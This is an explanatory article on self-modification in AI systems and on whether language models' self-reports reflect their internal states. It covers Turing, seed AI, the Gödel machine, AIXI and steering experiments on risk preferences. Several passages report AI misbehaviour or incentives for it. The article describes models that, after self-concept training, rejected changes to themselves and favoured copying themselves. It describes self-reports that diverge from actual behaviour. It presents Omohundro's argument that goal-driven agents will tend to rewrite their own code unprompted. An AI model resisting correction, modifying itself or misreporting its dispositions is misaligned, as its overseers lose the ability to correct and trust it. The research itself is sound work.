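# Self-modification in learning AI systems, and whether their reports about themselves reflect what is inside them

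## Programs, learning and self-reports: the background

Self-modification in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting change that a system makes to its own workings, so that it behaves differently afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs this ability to become generally capable, meaning able to handle roughly the range of problems that people can. Some hold that it must rewrite its own code or its method of learning, while others hold that a fixed program is enough as long as it learns. The question is about as old as the field, since Alan Turing was writing about learning machines in 1950.

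A second dispute concerns the statements these systems produce about themselves. A language model, a system that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, will readily answer questions about its beliefs, intentions and preferences, but it is much less clear whether the answers depend on anything inside the model. The two disputes are connected because learning makes a system's behaviour hard to predict from its code. Someone who cannot predict it that way may ask the system what it will do, but the answer is useful only if it depends on what the system has learned.

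### Programs and data

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows, and data are what the instructions act on. In payroll software, the instruction to multiply hours by the hourly wage is part of the program, while this month's hours are data. Nearly all modern computers store both in memory as numbers, an arrangement called the stored-program design. This allows a program to read, copy or overwrite instructions, including its own, as it would any other numbers.

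The line between program and data therefore depends on use. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, define a program as a structure of actions that a system can execute and data as the parts it cannot execute, and note that an item can switch between the two. The role also depends on the level at which someone describes the machine. A script in the programming language Python is a program to the person who wrote it but data to the interpreter, the software that reads the script and carries it out. So the question "has this system changed its program?" can have two correct answers, which causes some of the disagreement about self-modification.

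### How a network learns, and what happens when it stops

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The output y then goes to units in the next layer. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they determine how the network responds. As the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, they start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until inputs lead to useful outputs. The standard procedure measures the network's error L on some examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

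w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases, and η is a small step size. Nobody writes the final weights by hand, and the code that multiplies by them is the same before and after training. That code handles the weights as data, but for someone who wants to know what the network will do, they are closer to being the program.

The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the x's and y's change. These numbers, called activations, exist only while the network processes a particular input.

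Companies usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights don't change while it is in use, even when a user corrects it. The law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest case he mentioned was the Tab model from Cursor, a coding-assistant company that updates the model several times a day.

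A frozen model can still behave differently from one moment to the next, because it responds to its context, the text it processes to produce its next word. If the context holds three sentences with their translations into an invented language, the model may translate a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the term first meant a model's ability to infer and perform a new task from its context alone, and later work narrowed it to one type of network. *Nested Learning* itself uses the term for any adaptation to a given context.

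In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the task's progress and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. This code, together with its prompts and tools, is also called the scaffold.

### Four things a system can change

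Suppose a coding agent keeps failing because it runs a project's tests with the wrong settings. It might fix this at any of four levels.

| What changes | What the agent does about the tests | What people usually call it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or context | Saves a reminder and reads it next time | Learning, or memory |
| Scaffold | Edits the code that launches the tests | Self-modification |
| Weights | Trains its model on the failed and successful runs | Learning |
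| Learning method | Replaces the procedure by which it trains | Self-modification |

The usual terms for changes to an AI system do not reflect how deep the changes go. Editing a few lines of scaffold code sounds more drastic than changing billions of weights, probably because people think of code as the program and weights as something the program has learned.

The ordering has a practical basis. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of agents that retain what they learn from programming work, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the agent at round t as A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t), where S is assets such as memory and skills, H is the architecture (roughly, the scaffold) and θ is the weights. They observe that a lesson stored deeper, toward the weights, can influence more decisions but becomes harder to attribute or reverse. According to the Oxford Martin piece, someone can delete a harmful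 document that an agent retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also include an update mechanism, U, which takes the current agent and its recent experience and proposes the next version. Changing the learning method means changing U. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey with the same main title, covers agents in the physical world. It lists training objectives among the things that can evolve and cites systems that search for better algorithms and research procedures. Thórisson and colleagues had already allowed for changes this deep in 2012. Their scheme ranges from composing programs out of existing actions, through inventing new basic actions, to changing the principles that govern both.

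Keeping notes can improve a model's performance, even though it is a shallow form of self-modification. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) paired frozen models with an external memory that reduces each episode to rules in plain language. The success rates of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 rose as the memory filled, but stayed flat without it. Each model also improved on its own baseline when it read the rules the other had accumulated, so at least part of what each agent had learned was in the text and could be transferred to a different network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 played the card game Slay the Spire better when it could keep files of its own notes, and that its gain was three times that of the earlier Opus 4.8.

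Sources differ on what counts as learning. Transformer's article takes the strict view that a model learns only when it updates its weights, and that a frozen model with a database can only check its notes. Tablan and Taylor call their results continual learning. Zhou and colleagues count a note towards self-evolution only if the agent keeps it and later uses it, since storage alone changes nothing. They also count weight updates, as the deepest of their three targets. Thórisson and colleagues exclude most machine learning from self-programming because, they argue, adjusting parameters does not compose a program from actions.

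The mathematics does not settle the border either. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analysed the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They showed that running one of its blocks with a context is equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. In symbols, for a context C and an input x,

f_W(C, x) = f_{W+ΔW(C)}(x)

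where ΔW(C) is a small correction that the context determines. The stored weights W never change, though, and the correction goes when the context goes. That difference in persistence seems the best place to draw a line, even if the line is partly a convention. Self-modification, then, is a change that a system makes to its own scaffold, weights or learning method that persists and alters its later behaviour. Notes fall outside, although a saved note that reads "always run the setup script first" works much as a line of code would. A repair to a customer's software falls outside as well, and so does retraining that a company carries out on its own initiative.

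### What a self-report could be about

A self-report is a system's statement about its own beliefs, intentions, feelings, abilities or reasons. It can be informative only if there is something for it to describe, usually an internal state, which is a property of the activations or weights that helps to cause behaviour. Some internal states are passing, such as the pattern for aquariums that appears in a model's activations when it reads a paragraph about them and then gives way to other patterns. Others are lasting dispositions, such as a tendency to choose gambles, which is stored in the weights and affects behaviour whenever a gamble comes up. A model might report passing states well and lasting dispositions badly, or the reverse.

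A self-report can also be ambiguous about whether it describes the network or the character the network plays. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text by many people, which equips it to continue text in many voices. Further training, called post-training, then gets it to speak in one of them, as a helpful assistant with a name and a manner. "I am careful with money" might fairly describe this character as its developers conceived it, but be wrong about what the network will do when it has money to spend. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) compared Claude models with variants that had the same underlying network but different post-training, to separate differences in ability from differences in the character's demeanour and preferences.

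The character's statements can also shift for reasons that have little to do with any experience of choosing. The experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used further training to give models new descriptions of what they are. The descriptions contained no goals or preferences, yet some of the resulting models rejected changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often than before. These tendencies appeared only in answers to hypothetical choices, so they are weaker evidence about what the models would do than about the models' statements.

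A self-report tracks a state if it is accurate and would have been different had the state been different. These requirements correspond to accuracy and grounding, the first two of Lindsey's four conditions for introspective awareness (others define introspection differently). A report can be accurate without being grounded. For example, Lindsey notes that a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

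### An agent that prefers risk

Researchers could train an agent to always choose a gamble over a sure payment, using many examples that never contain the word "risk". Someone considering letting the agent manage a budget might then ask it whether it is cautious.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Google model to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Then they asked it, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also asked it to rate its attitude to risk from 0 (completely averse) to 100, and to guess how they had trained it. They classed every answer on their test set as self-aware.

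The change that produced this was tiny. Their method leaves a layer's original weights W alone and learns a correction to them, so that an input x gives the output

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where α is a scaling constant and r is the rank, which sets the size of the two learned matrices B and A. With r = 1, B is a single column of numbers and A a single row. One such correction, in one layer, gave the same perfect score as a rank-32 correction across all layers. A person could read every line of the code that runs this model and find no trace of its taste for gambles.

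Tracking requires more than accurate answers. The agent might have said "risk" because the question hinted at it, or because it always answers that way. One check is to train a second copy to have the opposite preference and ask it the same question. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, used a task of this kind, in which models learn without labels to pick consistently risky or consistently safe options, and then have to identify themselves as one or the other. They found that the training acts much like adding one fixed vector to the activations. The ten words that the "safe" vector pointed towards most strongly included "cautious" and words for reducing and lowering in several languages. They tentatively suggest that the model already has a representation of caution that affects many kinds of output, and that training moves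 the model towards or away from it. If so, the same change affects both the model's choices and its self-description. The report would then track the preference in the sense defined above, though perhaps without anything much like introspection.

But a model's self-reports and its behavior can also change separately. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added vectors to the activations of four small open models and measured both their questionnaire answers and their play in two gambling tasks. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or of broad personality profiles shifted the questionnaire answers beyond the range of random vectors in 31 of 40 comparisons, but shifted the play beyond that range in none. Vectors derived from the models' own choices shifted the play in all 16 comparisons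 and barely changed the answers. Combining one vector of each kind, with opposite signs, usually made a model report one attitude to risk while acting on the other. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because adding vectors by hand is not ordinary training. Still, a budget-holder who hears a model say "yes, I am cautious" cannot assume that the answer and the model's spending have the same source.

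How much that matters depends on where the agent stores what it has learned, which is the subject of the first dispute. Anyone can open the file if the preference for gambles is in a saved note, and a programmer can find it if it is in the scaffold. If it is in the weights, people have to test the agent, study its activations or ask it. Even a report that reflected the preference when it was made may later be wrong if the agent keeps changing its weights or its learning method. To get an up-to-date report, someone has to ask again, and the new answer has to depend on the agent's new state.

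## The case that a general agent must rewrite itself

Researchers who expect capable AI systems to rewrite themselves may mean that such systems must do it, that they can, or that they will tend to. "Must" is the strongest claim, because it means that no agent could become generally capable while its program and its method of learning stayed the same. "Can" requires only that an agent have enough skill and enough access to its own workings. "Will tend to" is a prediction that changing itself will often help an agent with whatever else it is doing. An agent may be able to rewrite itself, and have good reason to, without needing to, just as a taxi driver may be able to tune the engine but doesn't have to in order to drive.

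### From Turing's pupil to the seed AI

Turing described a self-modifying machine before anyone had a working stored-program computer. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he addressed the complaint that computers can only do what people tell them to do. He agreed that people had so far used them that way, but asked whether they always had to. He imagined a machine that could modify its own instruction tables (its program) when good reason arose. After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be getting the results its builders wanted, and much more efficiently. Turing said it would be "like a pupil who had learnt much from his master" and had added more by his own work, and he felt obliged to call this intelligence.

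He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", and said that letting it alter its own instructions provided a mechanism, but that "this of course does not get us very far". He also warned against expecting a machine to build up many instruction tables on its own, since no person adds very much to human knowledge either.

Three years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gave a practical reason for making machines that learn. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He proposed instead writing a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it. The experimenter would try different child machines and keep the ones that learned well. This would work much like natural selection but faster, because an experimenter who found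 the cause of a weakness could often think of a remedy. The machine would also learn rules about its own reasoning, such as a rule to drop a slow method once another was proved quicker. A teacher could supply some of these rules, and the machine could work out others from experience.

Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine sounds paradoxical. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, then they never change. He accepted that these rules are fixed, and answered that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared them to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it. Turing's learning machine therefore rewrites itself at one level and is a fixed program at another, so neither side can easily cite him. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from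 about 1951, also argues that a machine unable to learn would be exposed by repeating the same kind of mistake. That is a good reason to want learning, but it doesn't settle whether the learning has to change any code.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. But his argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people, so it can't show that self-modification is needed to reach general capability. The machine also need not change itself, since it could build a successor instead.

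Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" would reach general capability by rewriting itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a discussion site about AI and rationality, describes it as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds. This is one route to general capability, and it does not rule out others. Its speed would depend on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats this as an open question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyses limits on computation that would restrict the process.

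### No learning method suits every environment

The most direct argument that a general agent must rewrite itself starts from the fact that examples never determine what comes next. A program that has seen 2, 4, 8 will predict 16 if it looks for doubling, but 14 if it looks for gaps that grow by two. Researchers call such built-in leanings a method's inductive bias. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that a stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the method can learn, and makes it more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. An agent that has to cope with many environments would then need to change its bias, because its programmers could not have foreseen every environment.

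Thórisson and colleagues expect a hand-written system to fail unpredictably once its environment changes in ways its designers did not anticipate. They argue that to handle a wide range of tasks, a system "must be able to modify itself in more fundamental ways" than traditional software can. Their example is C4.5, a learning algorithm that produces programs for sorting inputs into classes. It learns from its data, but it cannot adapt when the environment produces inputs outside the boundaries its programmer set.

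Some people support the argument with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. For instance, if every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, half of those that begin 0101 continue with 0 and half with 1, so any method of predicting the next digit will be right half the time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replies that the theorems cover only a very special case, in which problems are drawn uniformly at random from a finite set. A simpler objection is that the theorems also apply to a program that rewrites itself, because the program and its rewriting procedure together are still one method of turning experience into action.

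The argument is still a good one against narrow learners that stay narrow, and C4.5 is easy to criticise because its method is narrow. A general agent's behaviour must be able to change a great deal, but whether this takes new code, new weights or only new notes depends on how general its original method was.

### A better method saves time

An agent with limited time can lose by sticking with a method that would have worked eventually. Suppose its remaining work will take N hours, and that it could spend c hours rewriting its method to make the work k times as fast. The rewrite pays if

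c + N/k < N, or equivalently c < N(1 − 1/k).

If the new method is twice as fast, the agent saves time as long as the rewriting takes less than half the time the work would have taken with the old method. An agent with decades of work ahead of it could therefore spend years rewriting itself and still finish sooner. The gains may also compound, since a better method of learning can make the next improvement easier to find.

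Rewriting itself could in theory save an agent an enormous amount of computing time. Universal Search, an algorithm by the mathematician Leonid Levin, solves a broad class of problems as fast as any method could, apart from a constant factor. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors because they don't grow with the size of the problem, but Schmidhuber says this one is typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Universal Search can never reduce it, because it cannot change the part of its program that conducts the search. He makes the same criticism of AIXI(t,l), a time-limited version of a theoretical agent called AIXI.

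This argument shows that an agent that can improve its method can beat an otherwise identical agent that cannot, provided there is an improvement worth the effort of finding. It would show that a general agent must rewrite itself only if no fixed method could become generally capable in a realistic time. The fixed method need not be Universal Search, which a slowdown factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would certainly make too slow.

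### Reasons for an agent to alter itself

Simple models treat an agent as separate from the world. But a real agent's code is stored on a computer that is part of the world, so the agent may be able to change that code. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that a system which pursues goals will therefore tend to improve itself, even if nobody gave it that aim.

His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot chooses whichever action it predicts will lead to the best chess. Better algorithms lead to better chess, so if the robot can access its source code, improving that code will rank high among its options. The same argument applies to almost any other goal, and to hardware as well as code. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a hundred-year life that spends ten of those years building itself a faster computer.

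Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a talk on the same material, Omohundro (2009) predicted that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would converge on one kind of architecture through learning and self-improvement. But he expects such systems to keep their goals, with rare exceptions. A chess robot that replaced its goal with winning at draughts would play worse chess, so the reasoning that favours better algorithms also favours keeping the goal.

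This argument supports only the claim that a general agent will tend to rewrite itself if it can. The agent needs write access to its own workings and a fairly accurate idea of what an edit would do, and it has to choose actions by their long-run results. A frozen model that can only answer questions has no such access. Even an agent with access might do better to leave its code alone, because a bad edit could damage the abilities it would need to repair the mistake. The argument also doesn't show that general capability requires rewriting, and an agent that can safely improve its own learning code is presumably already quite capable.

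### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber designed a machine that would avoid bad edits to its own software by first requiring a proof that an edit is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for the proofs.

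The proof searcher begins with axioms, statements it uses without proof. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also describe the machine's initial code. A program can contain instructions for printing all of itself, so including this description isn't circular.

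Another axiom gives the utility function, a formula for how well things are going. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each moment, and E means the expected value. Time spent thinking can mean less reward under this formula, because the machine might have earned rewards during the hours it spent on a proof.

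The searcher looks for proofs by running many small programs that write them. Each program w gets a share P(w) of the running time, and in the simplest scheme longer programs get much smaller shares. If w would need f steps to write the right proof, the whole search needs roughly f/P(w) steps. If there are fifty possible instructions, a program ten instructions long might get a share of 1 in 50¹⁰, making the search about 10¹⁷ times slower than running that program alone.

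The machine can also read parts of its own memory and add what it finds to a proof as a fact about a particular moment. Schmidhuber had to restrict this, because reading some parts of memory changes them. He points out that the machine may be unable to observe some of its own states directly, but it can sometimes deduce them from its code.

The search continues until it produces a proof of this statement for some time t₁ in the near future:

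u(switch to the new program at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

The machine then checks that t₁ has not passed, waits until then, and transfers control to the new program. That program may rewrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal because the alternative is to keep searching, and the value of searching already includes every better program that the searcher might find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that waiting for a better program isn't worthwhile. The proof also accounts for how the change affects all later changes, so the machine needs no separate system to supervise its self-modifications.

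One of his examples starts the machine with AIXI(t,l), which needs a very long set-up phase before it acts. If the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever, a short proof may show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. If nothing else is ever rewarded, the machine might even delete its proof searcher to save time.

"Optimal" has a limited meaning here. The result depends on the utility function, on the axioms being consistent, and on what the searcher can prove. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the machine can prove that a harmful change is good. Gödel's work also implies that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. It may never find a useful proof, and would then keep running its original software.

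Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. One obstacle is the search for proofs, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which ready-made theorems would make it fast enough to be practical. Stronger automated theorem provers help with the search, but they do not supply true axioms about a hospital or a stock market. The proofs are also unusually demanding because they must compare the system's whole expected future with and without a change. Löb's theorem also raises the question of whether a system can trust its own proofs. The systems people have built mostly rely on trials. Schmidhuber's group had earlier used a method that undid self-modifications unless the rate of reward rose afterward, and the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its code instead of proving them beneficial.

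The Gödel machine is strong evidence that a general agent can, at least in principle, rewrite itself, because it shows that a coherent design can leave all of its software open to change. It doesn't establish that a general agent must do so. Its first program also contains the rules for deciding when to change, and the hardware obeys the same laws throughout, much as in Turing's comparison with the Constitution.

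### What "self-programming" means

Around 2011, researchers working on general intelligence used the term "self-programming" for much of what this argument covers. Thórisson and colleagues define it as a system producing programs for itself, where designers supply the principles in advance but the system decides the details from experience. They say a successful system of the kind they favour will probably contain several hundred times more code that it wrote itself than code its designers gave it. They consider generating a great deal of code a logical necessity for such a system, because to improve how it acquires knowledge, it has to reprogram the code it was originally given for doing so.

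That necessity applies only to systems that improve their basic learning code, and it remains to be shown that every general agent must be one of them. Thórisson and colleagues are cautious about the word "necessary". They prefer to say that the design features they compare, such as being able to learn about one's own actions and goals, make a system general to a greater or lesser extent. They also warn that self-programming without good guiding principles leaves a system worse off than a traditional one, since more can go wrong. They add that however many levels of its own programming a system can change, "eventually the regress will stop at a certain level".

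Goertzel, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, set out to separate self-programming from ordinary learning and concluded that there was no sharp line. He asks the reader to imagine two systems that use the same ten thinking processes. In one, the processes are part of the basic software, while in the other they are content that the system has loaded on top. An identical improvement to them would be self-programming in the first system but mere learning in the second. He proposes a matter of degree instead. For a feature x of a system over a period T,

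self-programming(x, T) = amount learned about x during T × how critical x is to the system's intelligence.

Memorising ten thousand street names would score low, because the names make little difference to an agent's intelligence. A small change in how the agent weighs evidence could score high wherever the agent stores it, so training the agent's weights can also be self-programming.

Read this way, the claim that a general agent must reprogram itself is much easier to believe, but also much less controversial. Most people who think a fixed program is enough would agree that it has to learn better ways of thinking. The remaining disagreement is over whether this requires a special mechanism. Goertzel left that open, although his own OpenCog design assumed that ordinary learning mechanisms would be enough. He expected self-programming to be most useful when the environment changes significantly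 and the system becomes much more intelligent by using all its resources instead of a small part. He remained ambivalent about whether the concept was important for AGI.

### The bootstrap fallacy

The most direct objection to all this is that self-improving programs stall. Hall reports that many researchers in AI and cognitive science called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Decades of disappointing results supported them. Douglas Lenat built AM to discover new concepts, and its successor Eurisko to also discover new rules of thumb for its own searching. Both began well and then stalled. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, also stopped improving. The objectors could also point out that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and that individual people do not get exponentially cleverer.

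As Hall says, these failures are evidence about particular designs, and some of that evidence is now out of date. He described automatic programming as one of AI's least developed fields, and expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Coding agents now write and repair software, including their own scaffolds. A self-improving system no longer has to start from a program as weak as Eurisko, though it may still stop improving.

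Hall replies to the objection that at least two processes have kept going where AM would have stopped. One is evolution, which builds structures by searching among possibilities. Each structure enlarges the space to search, so he argues that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life unless something keeps the search manageable. He finds science the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, and many get stuck on a mistaken approach, but the community can try many approaches and keep those that work. If people can build one AI as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of them. He infers that rapid self-improvement would have to wait for such a community, and so would come more slowly than others had imagined.

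The history of science is evidence against a general law that learning systems must stall, though it can't show that progress will never stop. It is less clear whether it supports self-modification. Scientists greatly improved their methods by writing things down, building instruments and training students, while their brains stayed much the same. Someone who thinks a fixed learner is enough could cite this as their best example. But if the agent is the whole scientific community, it has changed how it learns many times, for instance when it adopted controlled experiments.

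## The case that a fixed program that learns is enough

Even if a general agent must greatly change its behaviour and its way of learning, its program could stay exactly as its designers wrote it, with everything the agent learns stored in memory. In the forum discussion *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, one participant called learning "basically mandatory" but thought developers could probably turn off deeper self-modification, at least until a system was far beyond human ability. Developers could do that without giving up general capability only if a fixed program is enough.

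### Keeping the changing code in memory

In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, a fixed machine that can do the work of any other machine if its memory holds a description of that machine. Similarly, an interpreter's code does not change when the interpreter runs a script that rewrites itself.

Two hypothetical programs watch the water level in a tank. The rewriting program contains the instruction "if the level is above 5, sound the alarm", and after a false alarm it overwrites the 5 with a 7. The fixed program contains the instruction "if the level is above t, sound the alarm". It keeps t in memory, starting at 5, and after a false alarm it sets t to 7.

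| Reading | Instruction in the rewriting program | t in the fixed program's memory | Output of both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 5 | 5 | Silence | Correct |
| 6 | above 5 | 5 | Alarm | False alarm, so 5 becomes 7 |
| 6 | above 7 | 7 | Silence | Correct |
| 8 | above 7 | 7 | Alarm | Correct |

Anyone who saw only the readings and the alarms could not tell the programs apart.

The same reasoning works for any self-modifying program. Let p be its current code, d its data, x the next input and y the output. At every step the hardware applies some fixed rule F:

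(p, d, x) → (p′, d′, y)

A fixed interpreter can store p and d in its memory and apply F itself. It starts with the same contents and follows the same rule, so its memory and outputs match those of the self-modifying program after any number of steps. A fixed program can therefore produce any behaviour that a self-modifying program can. The argument applies to a seed AI and even to the Gödel machine.

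Most fixed programs, though, are not interpreters. The tank program can learn a better threshold, but it can never learn to check the temperature, because nothing in its memory could make it do so. An interpreter needs enough memory for all the code, and somebody has to supply a useful self-modifying program for it to run. Using an interpreter is also slower than running the program directly. If it needs ten of its own instructions to carry out each of the program's, a day's work will take ten days.

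Opponents can reply that the self-modification has only moved to the code in the interpreter's memory, which still changes. That's true, but a program that rewrites itself also runs on a processor whose circuits stay the same, so both machines are fixed at one level and self-modifying at another.

### AIXI

An interpreter can copy a good self-modifying program, but it can copy a bad one just as easily. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is a fixed rule that is meant to be as good as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. The agent lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. It chooses

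a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might describe the agent's world, and U is a universal machine that runs it. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program's weight depends on its length ℓ(q) in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. The sums that alternate with the maxima average over what the world might do next, and each maximum represents the agent choosing its best action at a later step.

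Suppose that only two programs fit what the agent has seen so far. In a 10-bit program, a lever always gives a reward, and in a 12-bit program, it gives one only on the first three pulls. The shorter program starts with four times the weight of the longer one. If the fourth pull brings nothing, the shorter program no longer fits and drops out of the sum. The agent can then stop pulling without any change to the formula.

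Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) state in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. These include worlds that change over time and worlds that contain people. AIXI is optimal only on this average, and other agents earn more in some worlds. A program that rewrites itself is still, seen from outside, a way of turning a history into actions, so it cannot beat AIXI on this average. Whatever its new code would do after a given history, AIXI already takes the best action for that history.

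This is also an answer to the argument that every learning method has a bias that suits only some environments. AIXI's bias towards short programs affects how quickly it learns, but does not rule out any computable environment.

### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI's average depends on the choice of U, because a program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a damaging example, a "dogmatic prior" whose starting weights make AIXI expect zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI then follows that policy unless it already expects very little reward from it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, also undermines an earlier claim for AIXI, that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. It proves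 that every policy has this property when the set of worlds is as broad as AIXI's.

The usual reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, so the choice of U matters less as data accumulate. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may still matter in practice. The reply also seems weak against a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent less likely to collect the data that would correct it. But rewriting its own code wouldn't obviously help such an agent, since it would judge each rewrite by the same prior.

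A more familiar objection is that nobody can run AIXI. Hutter calls it only "limit-computable", meaning a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can ever be sure that it has settled. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a time-limited version, AIXI(t,l), which tries every program of up to l bits for up to t steps each and uses the best output. This takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle, and for programs of only 100 bits, 2^l is already about 10³⁰.

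Rougher approximations of AIXI work on small problems. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's language models may be approximations too, because training a large network to predict text resembles the way AIXI weighs possible worlds, and software built around the network could add the planning. They say the case for this is incomplete, and that current models do several things poorly, including learning continually.

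The objection most relevant to self-modification is that AIXI stands outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player. AIXI also considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world containing a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) points out. By contrast, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a real agent as smaller than its environment and made of similar parts, which is why it can improve itself.

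Wyeth and Hutter tested a simple repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. They proved that its predictions can go wrong even in a world that only repeats the agent's last action, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard adjustment to the probabilities removes this failure in worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter prefer "reflective" AIXI, which uses an oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about machines that themselves consult it. This version can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself, but it assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

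AIXI therefore shows that a fixed rule can be optimal for an agent that has unlimited time to think and whose code nothing can change. Such an agent would gain nothing from faster code, but a real agent might. Hutter expected that a robot with an AIXI brain would probably improve itself because this would help it earn more reward.

### Networks that learn without changing their weights

Neural network researchers made the question more practical by asking whether a network has to change its weights to learn. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that it does not. They showed that, for most of the learning methods then in use, a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a network that learns by changing its weights. In a recurrent network, signals travel round loops and so persist from one step to the next. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in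 *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, compare these signals to short-term memory. The signals store what the network has learned, and the weights encode the method of learning.

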